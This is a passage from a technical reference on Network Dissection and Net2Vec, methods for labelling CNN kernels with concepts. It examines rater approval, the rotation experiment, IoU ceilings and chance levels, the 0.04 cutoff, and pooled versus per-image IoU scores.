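| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5 the automatic labels do fairly well, though they score 20 points below the human phrases, which reach 91%. The test favors the human phrases because it included only kernels whose phrase raters had already approved. The 91% is therefore best read as a measure of how consistently raters answer, and so as a rough ceiling.

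The 71% applies to 194 of the layer's 256 kernels, which gives about 138 good labels, or 54% of the layer. Approval also varied widely by category. For the 114 conv5 kernels that people had described as objects, raters approved 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human phrases. For the 23 texture kernels, the figures were 39% and 96%. For the 21 scene kernels, the automatic labels did slightly better than the human phrases, with 86% against 81%.

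In some of the mismatches, people and the algorithm described the same pattern differently. People called one conv4 kernel "horizontal lines" and another "windows", while the algorithm labelled them "crosswalk" and "chequered". In conv1, where most kernels respond to simple colours and textures, Bau and colleagues attribute the low approval to Broden having few words for such patterns.

As in the 2014 study, raters saw only the images that activated each kernel most strongly, so they couldn't see missed lamps or weaker false alarms. The test also doesn't show that 0.04 is a sensible cutoff. On the CSAIL results page, only 102 of the 256 kernels in conv5 pass it. If raters judged a label for each of the 194 interpretable kernels, many of those labels must belong to kernels that the method doesn't count as detectors.

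### Rotating a layer

A kernel might match one of the almost 1,200 concepts by luck. Concepts might also be found throughout a layer, with no special role for individual kernels. Bau and colleagues quote an earlier finding by Szegedy and colleagues that there is "no distinction" between single units and random combinations of units, and they tested it on conv5 of their Places205 AlexNet.

At each position of the activation maps, the 256 kernels produce a list of 256 numbers, f(x). The researchers multiplied this list by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates it in 256-dimensional space. Each new channel is a weighted sum of all the old ones. The squares of the weights in each sum add up to 1, so a typical weight has a size of 1/16. If a lamp kernel has an activation of 16, it adds or subtracts about 1 in each new channel, where the other 255 kernels can easily outweigh it.

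A rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose of Q undoes it. If g is the rest of the network, then a network with

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

gives exactly the same answers from the rotated list r = Qf(x) as the original gives from f(x). If single kernels were no more meaningful than random mixtures, the rotated layer should have about as many unique detectors as before, though perhaps for other concepts. It had 80% fewer.

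The researchers also rotated the layer partway, using fractional powers of Q, and the count fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. The count fell in both, and more in the Places network, which started with more detectors. To check that a network can learn from rotated activations, they froze the convolutional layers of the Places365 network and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without rotation and to 51.7% with it.

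So chance matches with a long list of concepts can't explain all the labels. The rotated channels went through the same procedure, with the same threshold and the same 1,197 concepts, but matched only about a fifth as many distinct concepts. Training had given the individual kernels a special role. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how many kernels have a nameable meaning, since two networks can give identical answers and differ fivefold in unique detectors.

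An example in the journal version also shows why the score has to cover the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues looked for the best detector of each of five concepts among the original kernels and among the rotated channels. In most cases the original kernel had a higher IoU and also looked better. But for "head", the images that most strongly activated the best rotated channel looked highly consistent, and only its IoU over all images showed that it matched heads less well. Someone who judged channels by their top images alone could easily have concluded that the rotation made no difference.

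The experiment compares kernels only with random mixtures, so a carefully chosen mixture might still match "lamp" better than any single kernel does. Bau and colleagues expect concepts to align often with combinations of several kernels, and *Net2Vec* later searched for such combinations. The rotation also doesn't show whether the network uses its lamp kernel to recognise bedrooms, because the layers above receive all the information with or without the rotation. Testing that requires removing the kernel and seeing what changes.

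The experiment also doesn't show why training favours single channels. A plausible reason is that the network replaces negative values with zero in each channel separately, so during training the channels are not interchangeable with mixtures of them. The experiment can't test this because it rotates the network only after training.

### Comparing architectures

Bau and colleagues then compared the last convolutional layers of several well-known architectures by their number of unique detectors. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In the journal version, DenseNet-161 ranked second. They conclude that deeper architectures seem to allow more interpretability.

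These designs differ in much more than depth. The tested layer has 256 kernels in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-152, and more kernels mean more chances to cover another concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may therefore favour large networks. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of kernels, VGG scored highest. But that ratio is biased against large networks. There are only 1,197 concepts to cover, so ResNet-152, with its 2,048 kernels, could never exceed 58%. They preferred the plain count as a measure of how many different concepts a network covers. Neither number is a suitable measure of how likely a given kernel is to have a clear meaning, and the share of kernels that pass the cutoff would be closer.

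The scores of single kernels give another view of the comparison. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show two selected kernels per concept for three networks trained on Places365. These are the higher IoUs of each pair:

| Network | House | Dog | Train | Plant | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.293 | 0.126 | 0.172 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.137 | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.139 | 0.164 |
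| VGG-16 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.150 |

ResNet-152 clearly outscores GoogLeNet only for trains; for dogs, plants and airplanes, their best kernels score about the same. Even these showcased kernels have IoUs below 0.3, so the one presented as a clear train detector still has more than twice as many mismatched pixels as shared ones. GoogLeNet's second airplane kernel, number 759 in layer inception_4e, has an IoU of 0.144. The images that activate it most strongly show jets but also other white, rounded shapes, which the label doesn't indicate.

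### Training data and tasks

Among networks with the same architecture, those trained on Places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues repeat the explanation from 2014, that recognising objects helps a network to classify scenes. But many of Broden's labels come from ADE, a collection of scene photographs, so Broden may also suit the Places networks better.

They also examined AlexNet-type networks trained without human labels, for instance by putting shuffled pieces of an image in order, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, or colouring in grey photographs. These had many texture detectors and few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or Places. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, which is a useful check on the method because that network had seen only grey images during training. In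 a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet to write captions for photographs, and many object detectors appeared although the captions didn't include the locations of objects.

As in the 2014 study, kernels matched colours and textures in early layers and objects and parts in later ones. Object and part detectors began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. A kernel's label could change during training. Two kernels that first matched "road" ended up detecting cars and airplanes.

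Labels also changed when a trained network learned a new task. Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365, and 139 of the 256 kernels in conv5 kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. One kernel's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. This suggests that a kernel with an object label often responds to visual features that the object shares with other things, and that the label partly reflects which of those things are common in the images.

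### Dropout, batch normalisation and width

Bau and colleagues varied the training of the Places205 AlexNet one condition at a time. Three more networks that differed only in their random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the starting weights had little effect. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

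Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy was slightly higher with it (50.5% compared with 50.0%). The researchers suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its channels more easily during training, which would have an effect like that of the random matrix Q, but they didn't test this. It also can't fully explain the differences between network designs, because ResNet-152 uses batch normalisation throughout and has the most unique detectors of all.

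Bau and colleagues also widened conv5 from 256 to 768 kernels. The wider network had many more detectors and more unique detectors, with accuracy only half a point lower. However, the extra kernels may not account for the whole increase, because they had also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and connected the average of each activation map directly to the scene categories. Each kernel then affects a scene's score only through that average, which could itself encourage kernels with a clear meaning. With 1,024 or 2,048 kernels, the number of unique concepts hardly grew further. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it to recognise scenes. A limit in Broden's vocabulary would also produce this plateau.

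Finally, Network Dissection tests whether networks with more object detectors are also more useful for other tasks. When a simple classifier was trained on each network's last convolutional layer to recognise 40 kinds of human action, accuracy rose with the number of unique object detectors. But the networks form two clusters, and those trained with human labels have both more detectors and higher accuracy than those trained without. This difference is enough to produce a correlation even if detectors and accuracy are unrelated within each cluster. The most accurate network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, had fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet-152 trained on Places365.

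## What the activation threshold and the 0.04 cutoff allow

The number of detectors that *Network Dissection* finds depends on the share of activations above each kernel's threshold, which is 0.5%, and on the IoU cutoff of 0.04. Bau and colleagues derive neither value. A kernel that fires on so few pixels can't score high on a large concept, so the cutoff may be less lenient than it seems. Judging it requires knowing the highest score a kernel could reach and the score it would get by chance.

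### The highest possible score

Suppose that, in the images that count towards a score, a kernel fires on a share t of all pixels, the concept covers a share p, and the masks overlap on a share x. Then

IoU = x / (t + p − x).

This value grows with x, and x can't exceed the smaller of the two masks. The highest possible score is therefore

IoU ≤ min(t, p) / max(t, p).

The formula limits how high a kernel can score, though Bau and colleagues don't state this limit. A kernel can score 1 only if the concept covers exactly as many pixels as the kernel fires on. If t is 0.005 and the concept covers 10% of the pixels, a kernel that fires only on the concept scores 0.005/0.10 = 0.05. At the same t, no kernel can pass the 0.04 cutoff for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels.

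This matters most for colours. Broden's eleven colours together cover every pixel, so each covers 9.1% on average. A kernel that fired only on a colour with that coverage would score 0.055, barely above the 0.04 cutoff. If grey covered 15% of Broden, even a kernel that fired only on grey would fall below the cutoff.

Very rare concepts have the opposite problem, because every kernel has to fire on 0.5% of positions. A kernel that covers all of a rare object must therefore also fire on other things. Suppose 20,000 images have object labels, and an object appears in ten of them, the minimum for Broden, and covers a tenth of each. Then p, the fraction of pixels the object covers, is 0.00005, and the highest possible IoU is 0.01. To reach 0.04, a concept has to cover at least 0.02% of the pixels.

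These limits assume that t is 0.005, which holds for Broden as a whole but not for every category, because each category has its own subset of images and a kernel may fire more or less often there. The limits do hold for colours, since every image has colour labels. But only about a tenth of the images have texture labels, so a kernel that fires only in those images has a t of about 0.05 there. For a texture that covers 2% of the pixels in those images, the highest possible IoU is then 0.4 instead of 0.25, and no texture is too common to pass the 0.04 cutoff. Enlarging the activation map also changes t a little, because the threshold comes from the values before interpolation.

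### The score of a random kernel

If a kernel fires at positions unrelated to the concept, the two masks overlap on a share tp of the pixels on average, and the expected score is about

chance IoU = tp / (t + p − tp).

The chance level rises with p and reaches its maximum, t, when a concept covers every pixel. With t at 0.005, the cutoff of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times chance. For the texture kernel with t at 0.05, the chance level is 0.014, so the cutoff is less than three times chance.

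Each kernel also receives the highest-scoring of about 1,200 labels, which raises the score it can reach by chance. Suppose a kernel fires in a random 5% of 17,800 scene photographs, covering a tenth of each. A scene in Broden has 38 images on average, so the kernel fires in about two of them and scores 0.0015. But across 468 scenes, the highest count will be about seven images, which gives a score of 0.0055. This is nearly four times the average but still far below the 0.04 cutoff.

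But real kernels don't fire at random. A kernel that responds to brown surfaces will overlap with wooden furniture even though it doesn't detect furniture. The rotated channels from the previous section are a more realistic baseline because they mix the responses of trained kernels. They still matched about a fifth as many concepts as the original kernels, so a score above 0.04 doesn't by itself show that a kernel has a special role.

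ImRoU, a variant of the score, subtracts the overlap expected by chance from the intersection before dividing. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, list it among their measures and note that earlier work used it to reduce the number of scene labels. It has this effect because the correction is calculated separately for each image. A scene label covers the whole image, so all of the kernel's firing in that image counts as chance overlap, and at full weight the correction reduces the score to zero.

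### Precision and recall at 0.04

For a kernel that scores exactly 0.04, the overlap is x = 0.04(t + p)/1.04. Dividing x by t gives precision, and dividing it by p gives recall. With t at 0.005, the results are:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Chance IoU | Precision at 0.04 | Recall at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 4% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% | 23% |
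| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% | 4% |

So kernels with the same score can behave very differently. If grass covers 5% of the pixels, a grass kernel at the cutoff is right on 42% of the pixels where it fires but misses 96% of the grass. If lamps cover 0.5%, a lamp kernel at the cutoff is right on only 8% of the pixels where it fires. The lamp kernel is still about 15 times as precise as random firing, compared with about eight times for the grass kernel.

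La Rosa and colleagues applied *Network Dissection* to 50 randomly chosen units of an AlexNet. The best label for each unit averaged an IoU of 0.03, a precision of 15% and a recall of 13%. A single kernel with that precision and recall would have an IoU of about 0.075. The lower mean suggests that kernels with high precision often have low recall and vice versa, as in the table. For DenseNet-161, the mean IoU was 0.05, the mean precision 7% and the mean recall 15%.

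Recall is higher when measured by image instead of by pixel. On average, the AlexNet units fired somewhere on the concept in 32% of the images that showed it, and the DenseNet units did so in 52%.

### Is the cutoff too low?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls the 0.04 cutoff "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. He adds that even their best examples have an IoU of about 30%, and that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cutoff. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while as many as 37 units in ResNet match "airplane".

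He is right that the cutoff has no justification. But his phrase "highlighting the same regions in 4% of cases" treats IoU as a rate of agreement. At an IoU of 0.04, anywhere from 4% to 100% of the area where a kernel fires may fall on the concept. If the concept covered 1.7% of the pixels, an IoU of 0.30 could be about the highest possible score. The papers don't give these percentages, so one can't tell how close the best kernels come to their highest possible scores.

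Bau and colleagues use the same cutoff for every concept, which is a more serious problem than its low value. For a concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels, a kernel has to be perfectly precise to reach 0.04, while for one that covers 0.5%, a precision of 8% is enough. A higher cutoff would make this worse. At 0.06, no kernel could detect a colour that covers more than 8.3% of the pixels, and the average colour covers more than that.

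In 2017, Bau and colleagues wrote that different cutoffs change the number of detectors in every network but that "relative orderings remain stable". This supports their comparisons between networks, such as the finding that ResNet has more unique detectors than AlexNet. However, they don't report the counts at other cutoffs, so readers can't check over what range the orderings hold.

A stable order of networks also doesn't answer the objection that individual labels may be wrong. Suppose one network has 100 detectors and another has 80, and doubling the cutoff leaves 50 and 40. The order is the same, but half the labelled kernels in each network have lost their labels. The balance between colours, textures and objects within a layer may also change even if the order of networks doesn't, because these categories have different maximum possible scores.

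### Changing the activation threshold

In the journal version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues tested how the labels depend on the activation threshold. They varied the share of activations above it from 0.25% to 4% in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205. With a share below 0.5%, they found fewer objects. With a larger share, more kernels received general labels such as colours and textures. Two kernels that matched paintings and horses at 0.5% both matched "brown" best when the share was larger.

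Zhou and colleagues conclude that a strict threshold reveals what a kernel responds to specifically. A kernel's strongest activations may well be more specific than its weaker ones, but the ceiling on the score would shift the labels in the same direction even if they weren't. Suppose brown covers 10% of the pixels and horses 0.1%. When the share of firing pixels rises from 0.5% to 4%, the highest possible score for brown rises from 0.05 to 0.40, while for horses it falls from 0.20 to 0.025. At the looser threshold, no kernel could reach the 0.04 cutoff for horses. A kernel that fired at random would score 0.029 for brown, so even a slight preference for brown could take it past the cutoff. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change comes from the kernels and how much from the score.

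La Rosa and colleagues also found that lowering the threshold favours some label categories and penalises others. They call the usual threshold arbitrary and score several ranges of activation separately instead.

### Later settings

Most later work kept the 0.5% threshold, including *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021). In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) kept both the threshold and the 0.04 cutoff when they repeated the rotation experiment on newer networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, fewer channels passed after rotation, as in AlexNet. They then trained a ResNet-50 without the step that replaces negative values with zero at the end of each block of layers. The number of passing channels in this network stayed the same after rotation. The number rose in ConvNeXt,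 which also lacks that step at the end of each block.

These results support the explanation that replacing negative values with zero gives single channels their special role. They also show that the cutoff alone doesn't distinguish kernels from random mixtures in every network.

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues kept the cutoff at 0.04, but it was easier to pass for many concepts because they let each kernel fire on the top 1% of its activations. A concept can now cover up to 25% of the pixels and still pass. The chance level can also reach 0.01, so the cutoff is only guaranteed to be four times chance instead of eight. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, a score of 0.04 now implies a precision of 23% instead of 42%. The list of concepts also grew to 1,825, which gives each kernel more opportunities to match one by chance.

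The 2020 version avoids the problem of varying subsets. A segmentation network marked the concepts in every image, so each score covers the same images and t stays close to 1%. The network is not very accurate, though, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects.

The ceiling may also help explain why the airplane kernel in that paper had an IoU of only 9.0%. Five of the 365 scene classes concern aviation. If airplanes covered a fifth of every photograph in those five classes and appeared nowhere else, they would make up 0.27% of all pixels. If a kernel fired on 1% of all pixels, at least 73% of those pixels would lie outside airplanes, so its IoU could be no more than 27%.

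Descriptions of the method sometimes differ on which images to include. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) defines the score using only the Broden images that show the concept, rather than all images with a label from its category. This excludes false alarms in images without the concept and raises both t and p. If lamps cover 5% of the pixels in images that show them and a kernel fires on 3% of the pixels in those images, the chance level is 0.019, about half the 0.04 cutoff.

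### Small objects on coarse maps

The ceiling assumes that a kernel can fire on any set of pixels, but the activation map is too coarse for that. An AlexNet conv5 map has 169 positions, each covering 0.59% of the map, so with a threshold of 0.5%, a kernel fires on less than one position per image on average.

Interpolation can make the activation mask smaller than one position, but the mask's size then depends on the strength of the activation, not on the size of the object. For example, suppose that neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart and that only one is active, in the middle of a lamp of 10 by 10 pixels, with zeros at all the positions around it. If the activation is twice the threshold, interpolation produces a mask of about 157 pixels, and the IoU can't exceed 100/157 = 0.64. If it is four times the threshold, the mask grows to about 413 pixels and the limit falls to 0.24, so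 the kernel gets a lower score for responding more strongly to the same lamp.

Extending a mask past an object's edges lowers the IoU much less when the object is large. A mask that extends 8 pixels too far on every side has an IoU of 0.83 with a square object 160 pixels wide, but only 0.31 with one 20 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a kernel may not respond to the exact centre of its receptive field, so the enlarged map can be off by a few pixels. A shift of 5 pixels lowers the IoU of an otherwise perfect mask to 0.94 for the 160-pixel square and 0.60 for the 20-pixel one.

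A low score for a small concept can also be hard to distinguish from the score of a trivial mask. According to *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021), Net2Vec's masks for parts of objects have an average pooled IoU below 0.05, which a mask covering every pixel could also reach. The IoU of such a mask equals the concept's share of the pixels, so it would pass the 0.04 cutoff for a part that covers 5% of the pixels. A fixed activation threshold of 0.5% rules out such a mask, but methods that learn their masks lack this safeguard.

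Map resolution also differs between layers and networks. AlexNet's conv1 maps are much finer than its conv5 maps, so conv1 kernels can outline small objects more closely. Bau and colleagues call the score comparable across networks, but for small objects this holds only if the maps have similar resolutions.

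## Net2Vec: pooled IoU against IoU image by image

A kernel with a pooled IoU of 0.10 for "dog" may cover a small part of the dog in every photograph, or most of the dog in a few photographs and nothing in the others. Calculating an IoU for each image distinguishes these cases. Fong and Vedaldi calculated both kinds of score in *Net2Vec*, where they compared the best single kernel for each concept with a learned combination of kernels. Most of their results come from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used Broden as the probe dataset, and their IoU scores cover the 682 concepts with pixel labels, which exclude scenes and textures.

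### The two scores

Let M_k(x) be the activation mask of kernel k on image x, L_c(x) the mask of concept c, and X_c the set of images that contain the concept. Fong and Vedaldi call their pooled score the set IoU:

IoU_set(c, k) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|, with both sums over the images in X_c.

The individual IoU has no sums and applies to one image at a time:

IoU_ind(x, c, k) = |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

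The two are closely related. If U(x) is the number of pixels in the union for image x, then the intersection is U(x) times the individual IoU, and so

IoU_set = Σ U(x) · IoU_ind(x) / Σ U(x).

The pooled score is therefore an average of the per-image scores, with each image weighted by the area that the concept, the kernel's firing, or both cover.

*Network Dissection* looks for the best concept for each kernel, while Fong and Vedaldi looked for the best kernel for each concept. One kernel could therefore be the best for many concepts and another for none. In conv1, about 15% of the kernels were each the best for at least 20 concepts, whereas an even split would have given each kernel about 11. In the deeper layers, a substantial share of the kernels were not the best for any concept.

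### Changes to Network Dissection

Fong and Vedaldi list three changes to the original procedure. First, they apply the activation threshold before enlarging the map, whereas Bau and colleagues enlarge it first. With the original order, a kernel that responds more strongly to a small lamp gets a larger mask, and possibly a lower score. When the threshold comes first and the enlarged map is cut at one half, a single active position on AlexNet's conv5 map always gives a mask of about 157 pixels. Fong and Vedaldi kept the original order for their figures because it gives smoother outlines, so the figures don't show exactly the masks they scored.

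Net2Vec also stopped anchoring the activations at the centres of the receptive fields. This saves time but can shift a mask by a few pixels, which matters mainly for small objects.

The third change is to choose the best kernel on the training images and report its score on the validation images. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose all 256 kernels in a layer have a true IoU of 0.05 for a rare concept, but their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 because the samples of images are small. The best of the 256 would then score about 0.11 on the images used to choose it, but only 0.05 on average on new ones. Bau and colleagues choose and score kernels on the same images, so their scores are somewhat inflated, and the inflation is probably largest for concepts with few images.

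Fong and Vedaldi don't list the change that matters most. Their sums run only over images that contain the concept, while Bau and colleagues include every image with at least one label from the concept's category. A kernel's firing in images without the concept therefore no longer lowers its score. (The activation threshold still comes from all the images.)

Suppose 20,000 images have object labels and 500 of them show a lamp that covers a tenth of the image. The lamps then cover as much area as 50 whole images. A kernel fires on 0.5% of all pixels, which is 100 images' worth of area. Of this, 12 images' worth falls in the lamp images, including 10 on the lamps themselves. Over the lamp images alone, the IoU is 10/(12 + 50 − 10) = 0.19. Over all 20,000 images, the union also includes the other 88 images' worth of firing, so the IoU drops to 10/140 = 0.07. Nine tenths of the kernel's firing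 falls outside the lamps, but the first score excludes most of that firing.

The narrower set also removes the ceiling on scores for rare concepts, such as the limit of 0.01 for an object that appears in only ten images. If only those ten images count, a kernel that fires on exactly the right pixels in them scores 1, however much it fires in other images. The 0.04 cutoff from *Network Dissection* therefore means something different for a set IoU.

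Kernel 66 in conv5 seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals, and Fong and Vedaldi show it marking sheep, horses and cows. If its score for "sheep" is computed only over images of sheep, firing on horses in other photographs doesn't lower it, so the kernel can score as well as one that fires on sheep alone. Firing on horses would lower the score if it were computed over all images with object labels.

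Later descriptions of *Network Dissection* sometimes give the narrower set as if it were the original. The 2023 survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* calls the score "dataset-wide" but sums only over the images that contain the concept. Its formula differs from the original only in the set of images written under the summation sign. Scores computed from the survey's formula will usually be higher than those of Bau and colleagues, especially for kernels that fire on many things.

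### Six images

The following example uses six images of 100 pixels each to show what each choice does. The first is the worked image from the beginning of this reference.

| Image | Firing | Concept | Shared | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 28 | 42 | 0.67 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

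The kernel finds a large object in A and a small one in B, misses a small one in C and a large one in D, and raises a false alarm in E. Image F contains neither the concept nor any firing. Suppose also that the kernel's peak activation is highest in A, then in E, then in B. The same six pairs of masks give these scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over all images | 34/124 | 0.27 |
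| Pooled over images with the concept | 34/104 | 0.33 |
| Mean over images with the concept | (0.67 + 0.50 + 0 + 0)/4 | 0.29 |
| Mean over images with an IoU above zero | (0.67 + 0.50)/2 | 0.58 |
| Strongest image only | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mean over the three strongest images | (0.67 + 0 + 0.50)/3 | 0.39 |

Restricting the score to images with the concept hides the false alarm in E. The pooled IoU rises only from 0.27 to 0.33, but precision rises from 34/58 = 0.59 to 34/38 = 0.89, so a reader would think the kernel much more selective than it is. False alarms in A and B still count because those images contain the concept.

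Averaging only the non-zero scores leaves out the false alarm and the misses in C and D, which doubles the mean from 0.29 to 0.58. A kernel could therefore miss 99 of 100 objects and still score well.

A score from the strongest images also leaves out C and D, because images that don't activate the kernel rank low. But it can include false alarms if they activate the kernel strongly enough. The score depends heavily on how many images are used: the strongest image alone gives 0.67, the top two give 0.33 and the top three give 0.39. If E had activated the kernel slightly less than B, the top two would have given 0.58.

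### Large and small objects

Pooling favours kernels that find large objects. For example, in the four images that contain the concept, one new kernel might cover half of each of the two large objects, 20 pixels out of 40, and another might cover half of each of the two small ones, 5 pixels out of 10. Neither fires anywhere else. Both have an IoU of 0.50 in two images and 0 in the other two, so their mean IoU is 0.25. But the pooled IoU is 40/100 = 0.40 for the first and 10/100 = 0.10 for the second.

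Researchers who train networks to segment images have met the same problem, and have more data on it. The PASCAL VOC competition adopted pooled IoU in 2008, and many later benchmarks followed. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, trained 15 networks and tested them on 12 datasets with pooled and per-image scores. In Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, they found trucks of very different sizes, and three of the networks scored as follows on them:

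| Network | Pooled IoU for trucks | Mean per-image IoU for trucks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 84.9% | 55.3% |
| DeepLabV3 | 81.5% | 53.9% |
| UNet | 65.6% | 53.0% |

UNet is 16 points behind DeepLabV3 on the pooled score but less than one point behind on the per-image score. Wang and colleagues explain that UNet has a limited receptive field and does poorly on trucks close to the camera, but can find small objects. A near truck may cover hundreds of times as many pixels as a distant one, so a few near trucks largely determine the pooled score.

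Such reversals were the exception in their study, and the overall ranking of the 15 networks changed only slightly between pooled and per-image scores. This is some reassurance for comparisons between whole networks, but it may not apply to single kernels. A network trained to segment images finds most objects, while a single kernel often finds only a few, so the weight given to each image can matter more for kernels.

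The same problem occurs within an image. Suppose a photograph shows a lamp of 36 pixels and another of 4, and a kernel covers the first completely and misses the second. The per-image IoU is 36/40 = 0.90, although the kernel found only one lamp of two. Where annotators have outlined every object separately, one can score each object. The shared and missed pixels clearly belong to one object or another, but a false alarm doesn't, so Wang and colleagues divide the false alarms in an image among its objects in proportion to their size:

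IoU of object j = TP_j / (TP_j + FN_j + FP · S_j / ΣS),

where S_j is the size of object j and FP is the number of false-alarm pixels in the image. The two lamps then score 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.50. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) proposes another solution, which is to divide the predicted mask itself among the objects and score each part separately. In Wang and colleagues' tests, per-object and per-image scores were usually very similar, so a per-image mean is a reasonable substitute when the dataset doesn't separate the objects.

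A plain mean can also understate how well a kernel matches a concept, because activation maps are coarse. Even an ideal kernel may be unable to score above 0.4 on a small lamp, and if most lamps in a dataset are small, the mean will mostly reflect the map's resolution. Pooling is less sensitive to this problem because it gives images with small lamps little weight. Which average is better depends on whether the reader wants to know how much of the concept's area the kernel marks or in how many images it marks the concept reasonably well. A paper can report both, since they come from the same masks.

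The choice between pooled and per-image IoU matters little when all the objects are about the same size. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, used set IoU to score learned detectors for eyes, mouths and noses in three networks. Their images were collages of faces, with the features in the right places or mixed up. Their best detectors scored between about 0.23 and 0.35. Every image showed a face at a similar scale with all the features present, so neither the weighting nor the restriction to images with the concept could change the scores much. Rabold and colleagues also say that their detectors require a concept to vary little in size.

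### Images with nothing to score

Image F adds 0 to both sums, so it doesn't change a pooled score. Its own IoU is 0/0, so averaging over all images requires a rule for it. Counting F as 0 gives a mean of 1.17/6 = 0.19, and leaving it out gives 1.17/5 = 0.23. Counting it as 1, because the kernel was right not to fire, gives 2.17/6 = 0.36.

These differences are much larger in a large dataset, because most of its images don't contain any given concept. With 94 more images like F, the three rules give 0.01, 0.23 and 0.96, while the pooled score is still 0.27. A mean per-image IoU is therefore close to meaningless unless the authors state how they treated empty images. Counting them as 1 makes the mean a measure of how rare the concept is.

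Image E has a defined IoU, since its union has 20 pixels, but researchers still treat such images in different ways. When a network divides an image among several classes, Wang and colleagues leave the image out of a class's average if the class is absent, even if the network predicted it. When there is only one class to find, they score an image like E as 0. If F is left out in both cases, the example's mean is 0.29 under the first rule and 0.23 under the second.

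Leaving these images out makes sense with several classes because each pixel gets exactly one class. A pixel that the network wrongly calls "truck" is missing from its true class and lowers the score there. The single-class rule is a better model for kernels, because a lamp kernel that fires on a window takes nothing away from the window kernel. If the lamp score leaves out the image, the error won't appear in any score.

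### Zero scores and examples by decile

Fong and Vedaldi plotted the per-image scores for "dog" and "train". With the best single kernel, many images that showed the concept had an IoU of exactly 0, often because no activation exceeded the threshold.

The threshold is strict, but it doesn't force a kernel to miss dogs. At 0.5%, a conv5 kernel in AlexNet fires on an average of 0.85 of the 169 positions per image. If dogs appeared in 2% of the images, the kernel could fire on 42 positions in every dog image and nowhere else. If it misses many dogs, its strongest activations must occur elsewhere, or in only some of the dog images. The zeros support Fong and Vedaldi's conclusion that a single kernel doesn't fire consistently on a concept.

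They also write that these images "are simply not considered by the set IoU metric". This is wrong, because a missed image adds nothing to the intersections but adds all its concept pixels to the union. In the example, C and D add 50 pixels to the union and lower the pooled score from 34/54 = 0.63 to 34/104 = 0.33. The pooled score doesn't show how many images the kernel missed, though, and a missed image with a tiny object hardly changes it.

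The averages and standard deviations that Fong and Vedaldi print beside their plots do leave out the misses, because they cover only the non-zero scores. In the six-image example, the corresponding figure is the 0.58.

Papers usually illustrate a kernel with the images that activate it most strongly, which tend to look convincing. Fong and Vedaldi propose a fairer method, which sorts the non-zero per-image scores and automatically picks an example at every decile. For "dog" and "airplane", the masks from learned combinations of kernels were informative for most of these examples, even near the bottom, while the masks from the best single kernels made sense only in the higher deciles.

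This display clearly improves on a row of top images because it includes mediocre cases, but it omits images with an IoU of zero, which the kernel misses completely. If a kernel misses 60% of the dog images, the example at the "10th percentile" of the rest is at the 64th percentile of all dog images. Readers need the share of zeros next to the pictures. Including the zeros in the deciles would also work, though several of the pictures would then show no mask.

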